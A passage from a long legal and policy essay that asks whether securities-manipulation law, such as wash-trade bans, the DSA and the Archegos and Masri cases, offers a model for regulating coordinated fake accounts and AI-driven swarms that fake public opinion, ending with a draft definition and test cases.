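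The database has also raised privacy concerns. In January 2026 the SEC approved removing names, addresses and years of birth from it. Regulators can still follow a customer's code, but they have to ask a broker for the customer's name. On 20 November the SEC proposed to take over the system and pay for it with money from Congress (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail*). Brokers would keep reporting much the same data. The American Securities Association, a trade body that had called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", welcomed the plan. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), the 29 exchanges and associations now responsible for the system would lose that role, the public has until 25 January 2027 to comment, and the SEC has given no date for a final rule.

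Nothing like this exists for social media. Each network can see everything its own accounts do, but an operator with 1,000 accounts on each of five networks looks small to all of them. Outsiders see far less. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act helps somewhat by letting approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure, and their research must concern risks to the EU. The detailed procedure took effect in October 2025. It suits a university team with a year to answer a question better than an investigator who needs to know the same day whether 5,000 worried residents are real people.

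Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory" to fill some of this gap. It would be a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies that agree common standards of evidence and publish verified incident reports, using limited data that protects people's privacy. It would not punish anyone, but regulators could use its reports when they punish offenders. As described, it would also have no power to demand data, and the audit trail depends on that power.

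Biancotti and Ciocca (2021), in *Financial Markets and Social Media*, suggest a more official arrangement to protect share prices from online manipulation. Financial regulators, intelligence agencies and possibly platforms and academics would share information in joint centres, each seeing only what it needed. Biancotti and Ciocca warn that investigators may find it very hard to distinguish a sophisticated operation from spontaneous behaviour. Many people would also object to intelligence agencies examining political conversations to find out which are spontaneous.

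### An industry regulator

US exchanges and FINRA are self-regulatory organisations, which write rules for their members and must enforce both those rules and the securities laws. DiResta's Ribbonfarm essay proposed a similar body for social networks. When abusive high-speed trading became a serious problem, she wrote, FINRA worked with the SEC and introduced licensing requirements, and some exchanges banned particular strategies. Social networks had done little together, partly because they compete for the same advertising money.

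She described such bodies as voluntary, but federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to join FINRA, and the SEC reviews FINRA's rules. Twitter, now X, left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation in 2023. Social networks could leave an industry regulator in the same way unless a law required them to stay.

### The Digital Services Act in practice

The Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, is the nearest thing to Bennett's proposal now in force. Its heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year these companies must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to elections and public debate, and consider how fake or automated use adds to them. They must then take reasonable measures to reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit and appoint compliance officers. Bennett,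 writing about the 2020 draft, approved of its general direction but found the guidance on what counts as a risk too vague. He also thought it gave too much weight to the severity of a harm and too little to its likelihood. Since July 2025, companies have been able to cite the disinformation code, now part of the Act's framework, as one way of meeting their duties.

In December 2024 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, opened a case on whether TikTok had done enough to stop coordinated fake accounts and automation from exploiting its recommender around the Romanian presidential election. A year later it issued its first fine under these rules, ordering X to pay €120 million. X had sold blue ticks that suggested it had verified an account, without meaningfully checking who was behind it. Its advertising archive and the access it gave researchers to public data also fell short.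 In October 2025 the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were making such access too difficult as well.

Much of the DSA enforcement in 2026 has dealt with other subjects. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, highlights children's safety and addictive design. In late November a European Commission (2026) post announced another preliminary finding against TikTok, and the Commission accepted Meta's promises to make it easier to report illegal content and to complain about moderation.

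The finding that most resembles financial supervision came on 3 December. Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports the Commission's preliminary view that Meta had not done enough about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which used AI-generated images of public figures, or about the fake accounts that posted such advertisements in bulk, often automatically. The Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers' identities and send early warnings to outsiders such as banks. These measures closely resemble a broker's customer checks and suspicion reports. Meta can still respond, but if the Commission confirms the finding, it could fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

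The Commission also said that Meta's first four annual reports had identified the risk of scam advertisements and that the risk had remained largely unchanged. This is what Bennett feared, that a company would document a problem every year without solving it. The Commission opened the proceedings in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach even a preliminary view.

In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) argue that financial firms' periodic reviews of their models are too slow for AI systems that keep changing. They propose that regulators use their own AI agents to continuously monitor anonymised data from many firms. Annual reports seem poorly suited to an AI swarm that can change its message within an hour, so a regime modelled on finance should probably adopt its daily surveillance before its reporting requirements.

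### Identifying people without naming them

Few people would object if Meta asked a company that buys advertisements for its registration papers, but asking everyone who posts for identification would be harder to justify. An employee of a water company who knew that the supply was contaminated might speak up only under a false name, and a database linking the post to the employee could leak, or the company could ask a court for it. Schroeder and colleagues warn that real-name policies may deter bots but endanger dissidents, activists and whistleblowers. They add that millions of people online have no identification, that fingerprint and face checks create privacy risks, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts.

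The usual reply is that people can prove they are real without giving a name, and Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to allow "verified-yet-anonymous posting". In one design, a trusted body such as a government office checks that someone is a real person who has not applied before, then puts a digital credential on the person's phone. When the person joins a network, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the credential is valid without revealing whose it is. It also sends a code that stays the same for that person on that network but is different on every other network. The network can then refuse a second account without knowing who is asking. To run 5,000 accounts, the operator would need the credentials of 5,000 people.

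The audit trail's customer code is similar, but brokers still hold the names and regulators can ask for them. With a well-designed credential, nobody can connect the code to a name, which protects both the whistleblower and the operator. That would frustrate a prosecutor, but a supervisor might not mind, since the aim is to keep the fake accounts out of the count. However, if each network used separate codes, nobody could follow one operator across all of them the way the SEC can follow a trader.

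Operators could also rent credentials. If people lent theirs for $10 each, 5,000 credentials would cost $50,000, which is more than most residents with a grudge could afford but very little for a government. Regular rechecks, which Schroeder and colleagues suggest as a defence against hijacking, would raise the price somewhat. A credential also shows only that a person is behind an account, and that person may be letting an AI model write every word.

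A network could limit the loss of anonymity by letting anyone post but counting only accounts with a credential towards trending lists and like totals. Finance already works roughly like this. Anybody can say what a share is worth, but only people a broker has identified can add to the order book. The water company's employee could still raise the alarm, and the topic would trend if enough verified people took it up. But anyone who read the replies would still see a false consensus, unless the network also marked the replies from verified people.

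## The case that the comparison fails

Both the offence and the supervision depend on a faked crowd being similar enough to a faked price for securities law to serve as a guide. Sceptics think the two differ in the respects the law would have to rely on. Some also doubt that manipulation law is sound enough to copy, even in finance.

### The marketplace of ideas

In 1644 the poet John Milton attacked the licensing of books, arguing that truth was not a commodity for officials to inspect and stamp like cloth. In 1919 Oliver Wendell Holmes, a justice of the US Supreme Court, did compare ideas to goods, writing in a dissent that the best test of an idea was whether it could win acceptance in "the competition of the market". The "marketplace of ideas" is still a common argument for answering false claims instead of banning them. On this view, the water company should respond to 5,000 worried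 posts by publishing its test results.

Joo (2014), in *The Worst Test of Truth*, objects that real markets do not produce truth, and that the law does not rely on them to do so. Securities regulation is based on the assumption that markets are particularly bad at finding truth, so it controls information more tightly than other areas of law do. Wu (2020), in *Disinformation in the Marketplace of Ideas*, complains that lawyers do not take the marketplace metaphor seriously enough. Competition law covers monopolies, subsidies and agreements to exclude rivals as well as government bans, while American free speech law mostly does not address distortions by private parties.

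Joo thinks the marketplace metaphor offers no insight into how the law should treat speech, which is a problem for reformers too. A loose likeness to markets is no better a reason to police speech like a stock exchange than to leave it alone. Reformers have to show that the two are alike in the ways that matter, starting with what happens after someone fakes the signal.

### Nobody profits by correcting a rumour

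Suppose the spoofer has pushed the small company's shares from $10.00 to $10.10. Another trader looks for news, finds none, sells at $10.10 and buys back at $10.00 when the price falls. She makes ten cents a share, and her selling helps bring the price down. Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018), in *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, call people like her anti-noise traders. She doesn't have to persuade anybody, because her selling moves the price even if everyone else thinks she is wrong. Yadlin (2001), in *Is Stock Manipulation Bad?*, writes that a sudden price movement attracts analysts, so a manipulator with no real information may be found out before he has finished.

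Suppose a retired chemist tests the town's water and finds it clean. She can post the result, but it is one post against 5,100, and she earns nothing by being right. The water company does have money at stake, but readers know that and may discount what it says. *Democracy Harms and the First Amendment* (Pearlstein, 2022) notes that people prefer sources that confirm their views and do not always give up a false belief when corrected.

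In *The Market for Goods and the Market for Ideas*, the economist Coase (1974) argued that it is hard to imagine a system in which everyone who spreads an idea receives the value of the good it does or pays for the harm. Economists usually treat such a gap as a reason for governments to intervene, so Coase thought that, by their own standards, the case for intervention was much stronger for ideas than for goods. The lack of profit in correcting a false belief also makes a faked consensus more harmful, because nothing reverses it once the operator has stopped.

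Finance needs a law against manipulation even though it has anti-noise traders, who trade against mispricing. Fox and colleagues point out that these traders may not be confident enough to act, in which case the price can stay wrong until the company's earnings disappoint. Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, lose money to the manipulator and then again to the traders who correct the price. They protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, so other investors pay more to trade.

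The sceptics are right, however, that a rumour has no equivalent of the $10.00 to which the share price returned, so a court could not easily measure how far the fake accounts had moved the town's opinion. An offence that required proof of a distorted belief would probably fail for this reason. An offence based only on whether the accounts belonged to real people would still work, much as the ban on wash trades depends on whether the shares changed hands. Supervision would still work too, because a network can try to count its real users without knowing what they would otherwise have thought.

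### Politics is organised persuasion

An order to buy shares is supposed to mean that somebody wants to buy them, but few people expect political speech to be that candid. Parties give members a script and ask them all to post it at the same time. A union may campaign for a safety rule mainly because it protects jobs, and an industry may fund a campaign group that presents itself as serving the public. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay argued for the US Constitution in newspaper essays that they all signed "Publius". An offence of covert coordination would cover many of these practices.

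Traders have also accepted special duties. Brokers need a licence, members of an exchange agree to its rulebook, and customers agree to their broker's terms. People who argue about the water supply need no permission and have not promised to be frank about their reasons.

Wu answers that disinformation is not so vague. He thinks it is a mistake to treat all persuasion, even a hamburger advertisement, as propaganda or thought control. He describes disinformation as a bad-faith effort to corrupt public debate through lies, fear, conspiracy theories and attacks on experts. That description distinguishes a troll farm from a hamburger advertisement, but a court would find it much harder to distinguish a troll farm from a rough election campaign in which both sides accuse each other of scaremongering.

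A narrower reply seems better. Campaigners often hide their motives or who asked them to speak, but they don't normally invent speakers. "Publius" was three men writing as one, which if anything made their support look smaller. Inventing speakers is closer to forging signatures on a petition, which few people would excuse as ordinary politics.

The argument from special duties is also only partly right about finance. The Securities Exchange Act bans manipulation by any person, licensed or not, while the heavier duties to check customers and monitor trading fall on firms. The objection is therefore strong against identity checks for everyone who posts, but much weaker against duties for a social network, a company that chose to build the trending list and makes money from it.

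This objection would defeat an offence based on hidden motives or coordination alone, but not one limited to the use of invented people. The EU diplomatic service's definition of foreign interference rests partly on coordination, so it would be risky as a criminal law.

### The state as an interested party

SEC officials normally have no reason to care whether a small company's shares are worth $10.00 or $10.10. But the official who decides whether the worried residents are fake may work for the government that licensed the water company, or for a mayor with an election coming up. The Iranian accounts that came to light in September criticised the Republican Party, and the US officials who described them served a Republican president. That is no reason to disbelieve the officials, but a Democrat might wonder whether they would look as hard for fake accounts that attacked Democrats. A neutral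 definition of manipulation doesn't remove this worry, because officials can still be biased in choosing whom to investigate.

The government may also do the faking. Wu argues that a determined government could achieve much of what it wants through disinformation instead of censorship. If it also enforced the law against fake crowds, it could prosecute its critics' accounts and leave its own alone. *The Marketplace of Ideas* (2023), a commentary on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, claims that government failure is worse than market failure for misinformation on social media.

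Coase found this distrust inconsistent. People who expect officials to be competent and well-meaning when they regulate food expect them to be clumsy and malicious when they regulate opinions. He attributed this largely to the self-interest and self-esteem of intellectuals, who work in the market for ideas and would rather see others regulated. He remarked that people would dismiss out of hand a "Federal Political Commission" modelled on the FTC. Fifty years later, the FTC's rule on fake followers still does not cover politics. But even if officials are much the same everywhere, as Coase argued, they may have more reason to cheat when the subject is their own government. Coase accepted that different markets might need different arrangements.

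The state is not completely neutral in finance either. Governments sell bonds, and in September 2008 American and British regulators temporarily banned investors from betting that bank shares would fall. The law also sometimes lets the state punish lies about itself. Pearlstein counts more than 100 US federal criminal statutes that punish false statements in areas of concern to federal agencies, and other statutes punish people who falsely claim to speak for the government. Impersonating an official is quite like running a fake crowd, since both misrepresent who is speaking.

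Pearlstein also quotes Justice Robert Jackson's 1943 warning that "no official, high or petty, can prescribe what shall be orthodox in politics". It applies to a law against harmful falsehoods, but hardly to a law against inventing residents.

This objection probably weakens the case for supervision more than the case for an offence. A prosecutor must prove a case in open court before a judge who, in most democracies, does not answer to the mayor. A supervisor can put pressure on a network in private, while discussing its risk assessment, and the network has good reason to comply. The broad principles Bennett favours would leave more room for such pressure than precise rules would. Confidential reports of suspicion would be worse, since they could amount to a secret list of political campaigners.

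The objection seems decisive where ministers control the regulator. Elsewhere, an independent regulator could publish its requests to the networks, or universities could do the monitoring, as Schroeder and colleagues suggest. Wu would rely mainly on the press and the platforms, but he concedes that this fails if the government controls them.

### Fischel and Ross on real trades

The most radical objection came from within financial law. In 1991 Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that nobody had defined manipulation satisfactorily and that the law should abandon the concept. According to Yadlin's summary, their argument concerned manipulation through real trades, and they treated fictitious trades separately.

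Someone who buys shares to raise the price has really bought them, so Fischel and Ross could find no bad act to go with the bad intention. Another person might make the same purchase as an ordinary investment. A court would have to guess the buyer's intention, and honest investors who feared a wrong guess would trade less.

They also thought such schemes were usually self-defeating. In a busy market a purchase hardly moves the price, because shareholders will gladly sell and buy something similar. If the price does rise, it is because other traders suspect the buyer knows something, and they should be just as suspicious when he sells. The price then falls as far as it rose. Because he buys at the higher of the two quoted prices and sells at the lower, he loses money on average.

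Fox and colleagues answer the last point with an invented trader called Mani. He buys 1,000 shares a day for ten days, raising the price by ten cents each day. He then sells 1,000 a day, but this lowers the price by only five cents each day. He pays an average of $10.55 a share and receives an average of $10.75, so he makes $2,000 although he knows nothing about the company. If his selling had lowered the price by ten cents a day, he would have made nothing.

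Mani's scheme therefore depends on predicting when the price will respond more to his buying than to his selling. One such time is just before an earnings announcement, when market makers raise their prices quickly because they fear that anyone buying has inside knowledge. They relax after the announcement. Another is when there are plenty of bids but few offers to sell. Since many orders are hidden, he would have to place small test orders and watch whether new offers replaced the ones he had taken.

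A court can see those test orders. Fox and colleagues would punish a profitable series of purchases and sales that followed this kind of testing, because an honest investor is unlikely to trade that way. They concede that in the earnings case a manipulator looks no different from an honest investor, so the law should act there only on direct evidence of purpose, such as an email. Fischel and Ross were therefore partly right. Gina-Gail Fletcher makes a related criticism of US regulators in *Legitimate Yet Manipulative* (2019), a summary of her own work on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The regulators' theory that intent alone makes a real trade manipulative does not explain how the trade harms the market, which was a key reason a court dismissed the case against the trading firm DRW.

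The claim that manipulation defeats itself does not apply to fake crowds. Mani has to sell his shares to make a profit, but the tap-water operator has nothing to sell. Finance has similar cases, in which the gain comes from outside the trades themselves. In the 1980s the speculator Ivan Boesky agreed to sell a block of shares back to the company at the next day's closing price. Purchases by another trader, John Mulheren, pushed that price up and earned Boesky an extra $850,000, though Mulheren was eventually acquitted. Many fake campaigns fail, as IntelEye's comments apparently did, but their operators lose so little that failure will not deter many people.

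The objection about real trades does apply to belief manipulation. Five thousand invented residents resemble the fictitious trades that Fischel and Ross distinguish from real ones, but 5,000 real residents who post at an organiser's request resemble Mani's purchases. Yadlin would even defend some real trades made purely to move a price, provided the trader has good information. His example is a collector who bids far too much for a young painter's work so that the market will notice a talent the collector believes in. He also studied 45 shares that featured in Israeli manipulation indictments. Overall, investors would have done well to side with the regulator and sell at the manipulated price. But the 22 most heavily traded shares later did unusually well, which Yadlin takes as a sign that some of the accused had good information. The sample is small, and the shares may have risen for other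 reasons.

Someone who rallies real neighbours about a real leak is much like the collector. An offence that covered her would face Fischel and Ross's objection, but one limited to invented people would avoid it. Supervision mostly avoids it too, because a network can decide how much weight to give new accounts without knowing anyone's motives. Their worry about deterring honest people still applies, though, because a network that discounts every sudden burst of similar posts will also discount posts from residents who have all just noticed that their water smells.

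## What counts as manipulation when there is no price

Nobody can know what the town would have thought of its water without the 5,000 fake accounts, so the usefulness of manipulation law as a model depends on how much its definitions rely on knowing the right price. American and European law contain at least six definitions, and some hardly mention price.

### The Securities Exchange Act

Section 9(a)(1) of the Act, the narrowest of them, covers wash trades and matched orders. In a matched order, someone places an order knowing that an accomplice is placing an opposite one of about the same size, at about the same time and price. The purpose must be to create a false or misleading appearance of active trading or of the market in the security. A wash trader who sells 1,000 shares to himself for that purpose at the going price of $10.00 has broken the law even if the price never moves.

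Section 9(a)(2) covers a series of trades that creates "actual or apparent active trading" or moves the price, if the purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. Fox and colleagues point out that almost any trading strategy meets the first condition, because every purchase is a real trade and many purchases move the price. A pension fund that buys 100,000 shares in a week makes real trades and moves the price, so only the vague purpose requirement distinguishes it from a manipulator.

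Section 10(b) bans "any manipulative or deceptive device" that breaks an SEC rule, but does not define "manipulative". The SEC's main rule under it, Rule 10b-5, bans fraud and misleading statements. As Dolgopolov notes in *The Doctrinal Quandary of Manipulative Practices in Securities Markets*, the rule mentions manipulation only in its heading, so judges have had to supply the meaning.

The Supreme Court read "manipulation" narrowly in *Santa Fe Industries v. Green* (1977). Santa Fe owned 95 per cent of a timber company and used Delaware law to force out the other shareholders at $150 a share. The shareholders said their shares were worth at least $772. Santa Fe had disclosed the relevant facts, and the Court ruled that paying too little was not manipulation. It treated the word as almost a technical term for practices such as wash sales, matched orders and rigged prices, which mislead investors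 by artificially affecting market activity.

In *Schreiber v. Burlington Northern* (1985), the Court went further by holding that conduct is not manipulative unless it is deceptive. Thel's *Regulation of Manipulation Under Section 10(b)* (1988) argues that this misreads the Act. Section 2, in which Congress gave its reasons for regulating, is almost entirely about the importance of market prices and does not mention disclosure. Thel concludes that practices are manipulative if they undermine the proper functioning of the markets, and that the SEC may regulate almost any conduct that influences prices. He concedes that Congress wrote Section 2 mainly to show that it had the constitutional power to act.

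Thel's reading may be more accurate historically, but it would be an alarming model for regulating public debate. A regulator with power over anything that undermines the proper functioning of public opinion could act against nearly anyone. The Court's requirement of deception leaves the regulator much less discretion.

The most useful wording comes from *ATSI Communications v. Shaar Fund* (2007), in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, said manipulation requires market activity aimed at deceiving investors about how other people in the market have valued a security. ATSI, a small telecoms company, had sold investors preferred shares that converted into more ordinary shares the lower the price fell. It accused them of driving the price down by short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The court ruled against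 ATSI, holding that short selling is not manipulation by itself, even in large volumes.

A fake crowd deceives people about how others have judged a claim. The court's formula needs only one change to cover this, which is to make the object of the judgment a claim instead of a security. A reader can be wrong about what other people think whether or not their opinion has a price.

### Futures law and the artificial price

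American futures law developed separately. The Commodity Exchange Act forbids manipulating a price but does not define manipulation, and the CFTC and the courts have settled on a four-part test. The accused must have been able to influence the price and must have specifically intended to create an artificial one. An artificial price must have existed, and the accused must have caused it.

This test can cover schemes in which nobody lies. Suppose a trader buys nearly all the wheat in a city's warehouses, and also buys futures contracts that oblige other people to deliver wheat there on 1 May. To meet their contracts, they have to buy wheat from him, and he charges $9 a bushel when wheat costs $6 in the next city. Everyone knows why the price is high. The complaint is that his control of the supply raised it, which a court can establish by comparing it with the price in the next city.

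Even with that kind of evidence, artificiality is hard to establish. In the DRW case, decided in 2018, the firm had repeatedly bid above other traders for an interest-rate contract, and the exchange used those bids to set the contract's daily price. The judge accepted that DRW honestly thought the contract was worth more than the market price, so the CFTC had not shown that the resulting price was artificial.

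The 2010 ban on spoofing avoids all of this because the offence is placing an order with the intent to cancel it. No artificial price has to exist, and nobody has to have responded to the order.

### Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation

European law uses both approaches in Article 12, which treats a trade, an order or any other behaviour as market manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. The same applies if it secures, or is likely to secure, the price at "an abnormal or artificial level". Separate paragraphs cover trades that use deception, false information spread through the media or the internet, and false figures supplied to a benchmark.

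To escape the provisions on false signals and artificial prices, the accused must prove both that they had legitimate reasons for the trade and that their conduct conformed to an accepted market practice. A national regulator must have approved the practice in advance. Few such practices exist, and most concern contracts under which a company pays a broker to keep its shares easy to trade.

Article 12 also gives examples of manipulation, such as taking a position in a security, voicing an opinion about it in the media and profiting from the effect on its price, without properly disclosing the conflict of interest. This can be manipulation even if the opinion is sincere and correct, because the audience doesn't know what the speaker stands to gain.

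### Real trades with a bad purpose

Fox and colleagues distinguish three types of manipulation. In naked open-market manipulation, the trader profits from the trades alone, as their invented trader Mani did. In open-market manipulation with an external interest, the trades may lose money but produce a gain elsewhere, as when Mulheren's purchases enriched Boesky. In misstatement manipulation, someone spreads a falsehood and trades on the reaction.

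They would call a strategy illegal only if it passes four tests. First, it must be distinguishable in principle from acceptable trading and cause social harm. Second, it must fit the ordinary meaning of "manipulation". Third, it must be profitable often enough to matter. Fourth, banning it must do more good than the harm caused by deterring honest people. None of these tests is specific to finance, though the third would have to count political gains as well as profits.

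American courts disagree about the two open-market types. In *SEC v. Masri* (2007), an investor had sold options that would cost him money if the shares of a Mexican broadcaster closed below $5. The SEC said that he bought heavily just before the close to keep the price above that level. A federal judge in New York held that a real purchase can be manipulation if the buyer would not have made it without wanting to move the price artificially. The reasoning is that other traders take a purchase as a sign that the buyer wants the shares at that price, and this buyer allegedly did not. Six years earlier, an appeals court in Philadelphia had required more than real trades and a bad motive, such as conduct that puts inaccurate information into the market.

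Gina-Gail Fletcher argues in a 2018 *Duke Law Journal* article that regulators should start from the harm that trades do to the market's efficiency and integrity. That approach seems sound for finance, where economists can at least estimate such harm, but it would be harder to apply to public debate, because people disagree about what an efficient debate would look like.

The theory behind *Masri* has nevertheless succeeded in court recently. On 26 December 2017 Neil Phillips, co-founder of the British hedge fund Glen Point, sold hundreds of millions of dollars for South African rand until a dollar bought fewer than 12.50 rand, which triggered an option worth $20 million. Every trade was real, but a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, and the Second Circuit upheld the conviction in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Glen Point's Neil Phillips Loses Bid to Undo Fraud Conviction*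 (2025). In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), his lawyers, Fisher, Hecker and colleagues, asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that the ruling conflicts with one from another appeals court.

### Archegos

The largest recent test is the prosecution of Bill Hwang, whose private investment firm Archegos reached a value of about $36 billion and collapsed in March 2021. Archegos relied heavily on swaps, contracts in which a bank pays its client when a share's price rises and the client pays the bank when it falls. The banks bought the shares to cover themselves, so public filings showed the banks as the owners. When ViacomCBS shares fell, the banks demanded money that Archegos did not have, and the banks lost about $10 billion.

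Morrison Foerster (2024), a law firm writing before the trial, argued that the trades lacked the usual marks of illegality because Archegos had made them on the open market. Hwang's lawyer told the jury that the trading was disastrous but legal. Banking Dive reports that the jury convicted Hwang on ten of eleven counts and acquitted him on the other, a manipulation count concerning the Chinese video company iQIYI. In November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison (Neumeister, *Archegos founder Bill Hwang sentenced to 18 years for fraud*, 2024).

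The verdict does not settle whether real trades alone can be manipulation. *Statement Of U.S. Attorney Damian Williams On The Convictions*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes a single scheme in which Hwang lied to banks to get capital and then used it to inflate share prices. The lies make the case look like ordinary fraud, but Hwang told them to lenders, not to the investors who bought the shares at inflated prices, so it is not obvious that they made his purchases misleading to the market.

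A better argument for calling the purchases deceptive is that other traders would probably have taken them for demand from several separate investors, when nearly all of the buying came from one. Archegos spread its positions over several banks, and each saw only part of the total. On that view, Hwang was more like someone who runs a network of fake accounts than like Masri.

Edward Imperatore, a former federal prosecutor who followed the trial, told Bloomberg that there were viable arguments about the definition of manipulation and called it "a murky area of the law" (report carried by The Edge Singapore). Hwang appealed, and the Second Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Law360's *USA v. HWANG* described him in December 2025 as serving his sentence, while Finance News Network's *Hwang Seeks Presidential Pardon After Fraud Conviction* describes him as free on bail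 during the appeal. Reuters' *Archegos' Bill Hwang requests pardon for massive fraud* (2026) reports that he applied for a presidential pardon in 2025. A pardon could end the case before the court explains what was wrong with the trades.

A law on fake crowds should probably not borrow open-market manipulation doctrine. Under the *Masri* test, even a resident worried about the water would count as a manipulator if she posted about it only because an organiser asked her to help make the topic trend.

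### Two families of definition

In its 1913 report on the power of Wall Street, Congress's Pujo Committee proposed banning trades intended to give "a false or misleading appearance of activity" or to artificially depress or inflate a price. Later legal definitions of manipulation fall into two groups, based on false appearance or artificial price, though some use both. Section 9(a)(2) does not fit neatly into either group.

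| Provision | What the accused must have done | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Section 9(a)(1) | Made wash trades or matched orders to create a false appearance of activity | False signal |
| Section 9(a)(2) | Created activity or moved the price to induce others to trade | Neither cleanly |
| Section 10(b), as the Supreme Court reads it | Deceived investors by artificially affecting market activity | False signal |
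| Four-part futures test | Caused an artificial price on purpose | Artificial price |
| Futures spoofing ban | Placed an order intending to cancel it | False signal |
| EU Article 12 | Given false signals, or secured an abnormal or artificial price | Both |

Dolgopolov thinks artificial pricing is the essence of market manipulation, and he asks whether false activity can be logically separated from it. He has a point economically, since nobody would bother to fake activity that had no chance of affecting a price. But the law does separate the two, as Section 9(a)(1) shows. A ban on false signals protects the price without requiring anyone to measure it, and a law for online opinion needs the same feature.

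Suppose 4,000 real people post about the tap water on the second day, and 2,800 of them, or 70 per cent, are worried. To call that figure artificial, a court would need to know what it would have been without the fake accounts. The previous day's 50 per cent is a poor baseline, because it came from 200 people who happened to care early. The trending list may have misled some of the 4,000, but others may have tasted something odd or heard from a cousin at the water company. The next town cannot serve as a comparison, because its residents drink different water.

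A good opinion survey might produce an estimate, but it is harder to decide which influences on opinion are legitimate. Commodities lawyers broadly agree on the legitimate forces of supply and demand, but there is no comparable agreement about opinion. People change their minds because of sermons, advertisements, jokes and conversations with relatives. An agency would have to decide which of these influences are proper and then announce the opinion that they alone would have produced. This would be an official benchmark of true opinion, and a government could use it to describe any unwelcome shift in opinion as manipulated.

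Some online signals do have a natural level. If the network deletes the fake posts, the count for the first day falls from 5,200 to 200, so one could reasonably call 5,200 artificial. However, the network has to identify the fake accounts before it can calculate the natural level. Once a court knows which accounts were fake, it needs nothing more to find manipulation under a false-signal definition, though the size of the difference might help it set a fine.

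Dropping the artificial-price family leaves a gap, because the wheat trader has counterparts in the media. Someone who openly buys every newspaper and radio station in a region, or a network's owner who ranks his own opinions first and admits it, can shift what people think others think without inventing fake people. A law based on false signals would not cover them, so any remedy would have to come from rules on competition and media ownership.

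### A model definition

The following draft wording combines the false appearance in Section 9(a)(1) with the *ATSI* court's concern with what people believe about one another's judgments. It is meant for testing the comparison, and no legislature has adopted it.

Manipulation of apparent opinion means secretly controlling many seemingly independent accounts to give a false impression of how many people hold or share a view.

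"Control" means deciding what an account posts, instead of a real account holder deciding. It corresponds to unchanged ownership in a wash trade. Control is "covert" if an ordinary reader could not easily discover it. "Many" is not a fixed number, because seven invented neighbours could dominate a village forum that gets ten posts a week. "Share" includes passing a post on, since a trending list counts attention as well as agreement. The words "so as to" leave open whether the operator must intend the false impression, which is a difficult question when software chooses the posts.

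Whether an impression is false depends partly on what readers expect. Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million in 2022 from Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency exchange that ran on software, and argued that the software allowed everything he did. Law360's *3 rulings show hurdles to proving market manipulation fraud* (2025) explains that a platform's design can be relevant because it shapes what participants expect of one another. But the court did not think Mango's design was relevant to his dealings on other platforms. In the same way, if a network told everyone that any user may run 100 bots, the bots would mislead few of its own users. A newspaper that quoted the network's trending list could still mislead readers who had never heard of the rule.

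### An AI swarm that posts only true statements

The draft covers this case because, even if the water really is contaminated and every message links to an accurate laboratory report, the swarm misleads readers about how many residents are worried. The suspected Chinese network that X removed in August was similar. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* describes posts that amplified American citizens' legitimate objections to data centres. *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026) reports X's view that the posts could have manipulated the debate over AI and energy policy. The network also harmed opponents of data centres, because their critics could now dismiss real objections as Chinese propaganda.

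This is also where the draft is most open to the objection that it is too broad. A lone chemist who discovered the contamination and used 50 fake accounts to get anyone to notice might have saved lives, but she would be guilty. She could instead have posted under one name, real or invented, or persuaded neighbours to join her. If the law allowed a defence for true messages, every operator would claim it, and courts would again have to decide whether the water was contaminated. It would be better to treat the danger she was trying to prevent as a reason for a lighter penalty, or for not prosecuting.

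### Volunteers who openly post a shared script

The draft does not cover 5,000 union members who post the same paragraph on the same morning, because each decides whether to post it and the count of 5,000 is accurate. It would not cover them even if the union had not disclosed that it wrote the paragraph, because that would conceal who wrote the words, not how many people posted them.

AI complicates this case. A campaign could offer its supporters an app that takes over their accounts and posts for them every day, in a different style for each person, without readers knowing. If 5,000 supporters agree to this and all hold the view being posted, readers get a correct impression of how many people hold it, so the draft still does not apply. It would apply if the same people had rented out their accounts for $10 each without caring about the cause. But from the outside, a supporter who signed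 up two years ago and has since lost interest looks the same as one who is still committed.

### An advocacy group that hides its funder

A group that campaigns against chlorine in drinking water might get all its money from a company that sells water filters. The group has deceived people about its motives, but the draft does not cover it because it is one group and appears to be one group. The draft would apply if the company set up 20 residents' associations with no residents as members, provided the law treated an organisation's account like a person's.

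Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, describes a case between the two. Over more than a year, a marketing company probably paid more than 80 influencers on X to endorse articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, including some that defended selling Nvidia's chips to China. Most of the posts did not mention payment, though one disclosed that it was an advertisement.

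The influencers are real people who could presumably have refused, so nobody controlled their accounts in the draft's sense. Yet a reader who saw 80 commentators express the same opinion would have overestimated how many had reached it independently. The draft does not cover this. Widening "control" to include payment would catch the influencers, but also every campaign that pays its staff to post. Article 12's example of an undisclosed conflict of interest is a better model. A separate rule could require people who take money for an opinion to disclose the payment, and make failing to do so the offence.

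### The accounts that defended Nvidia's chief executive

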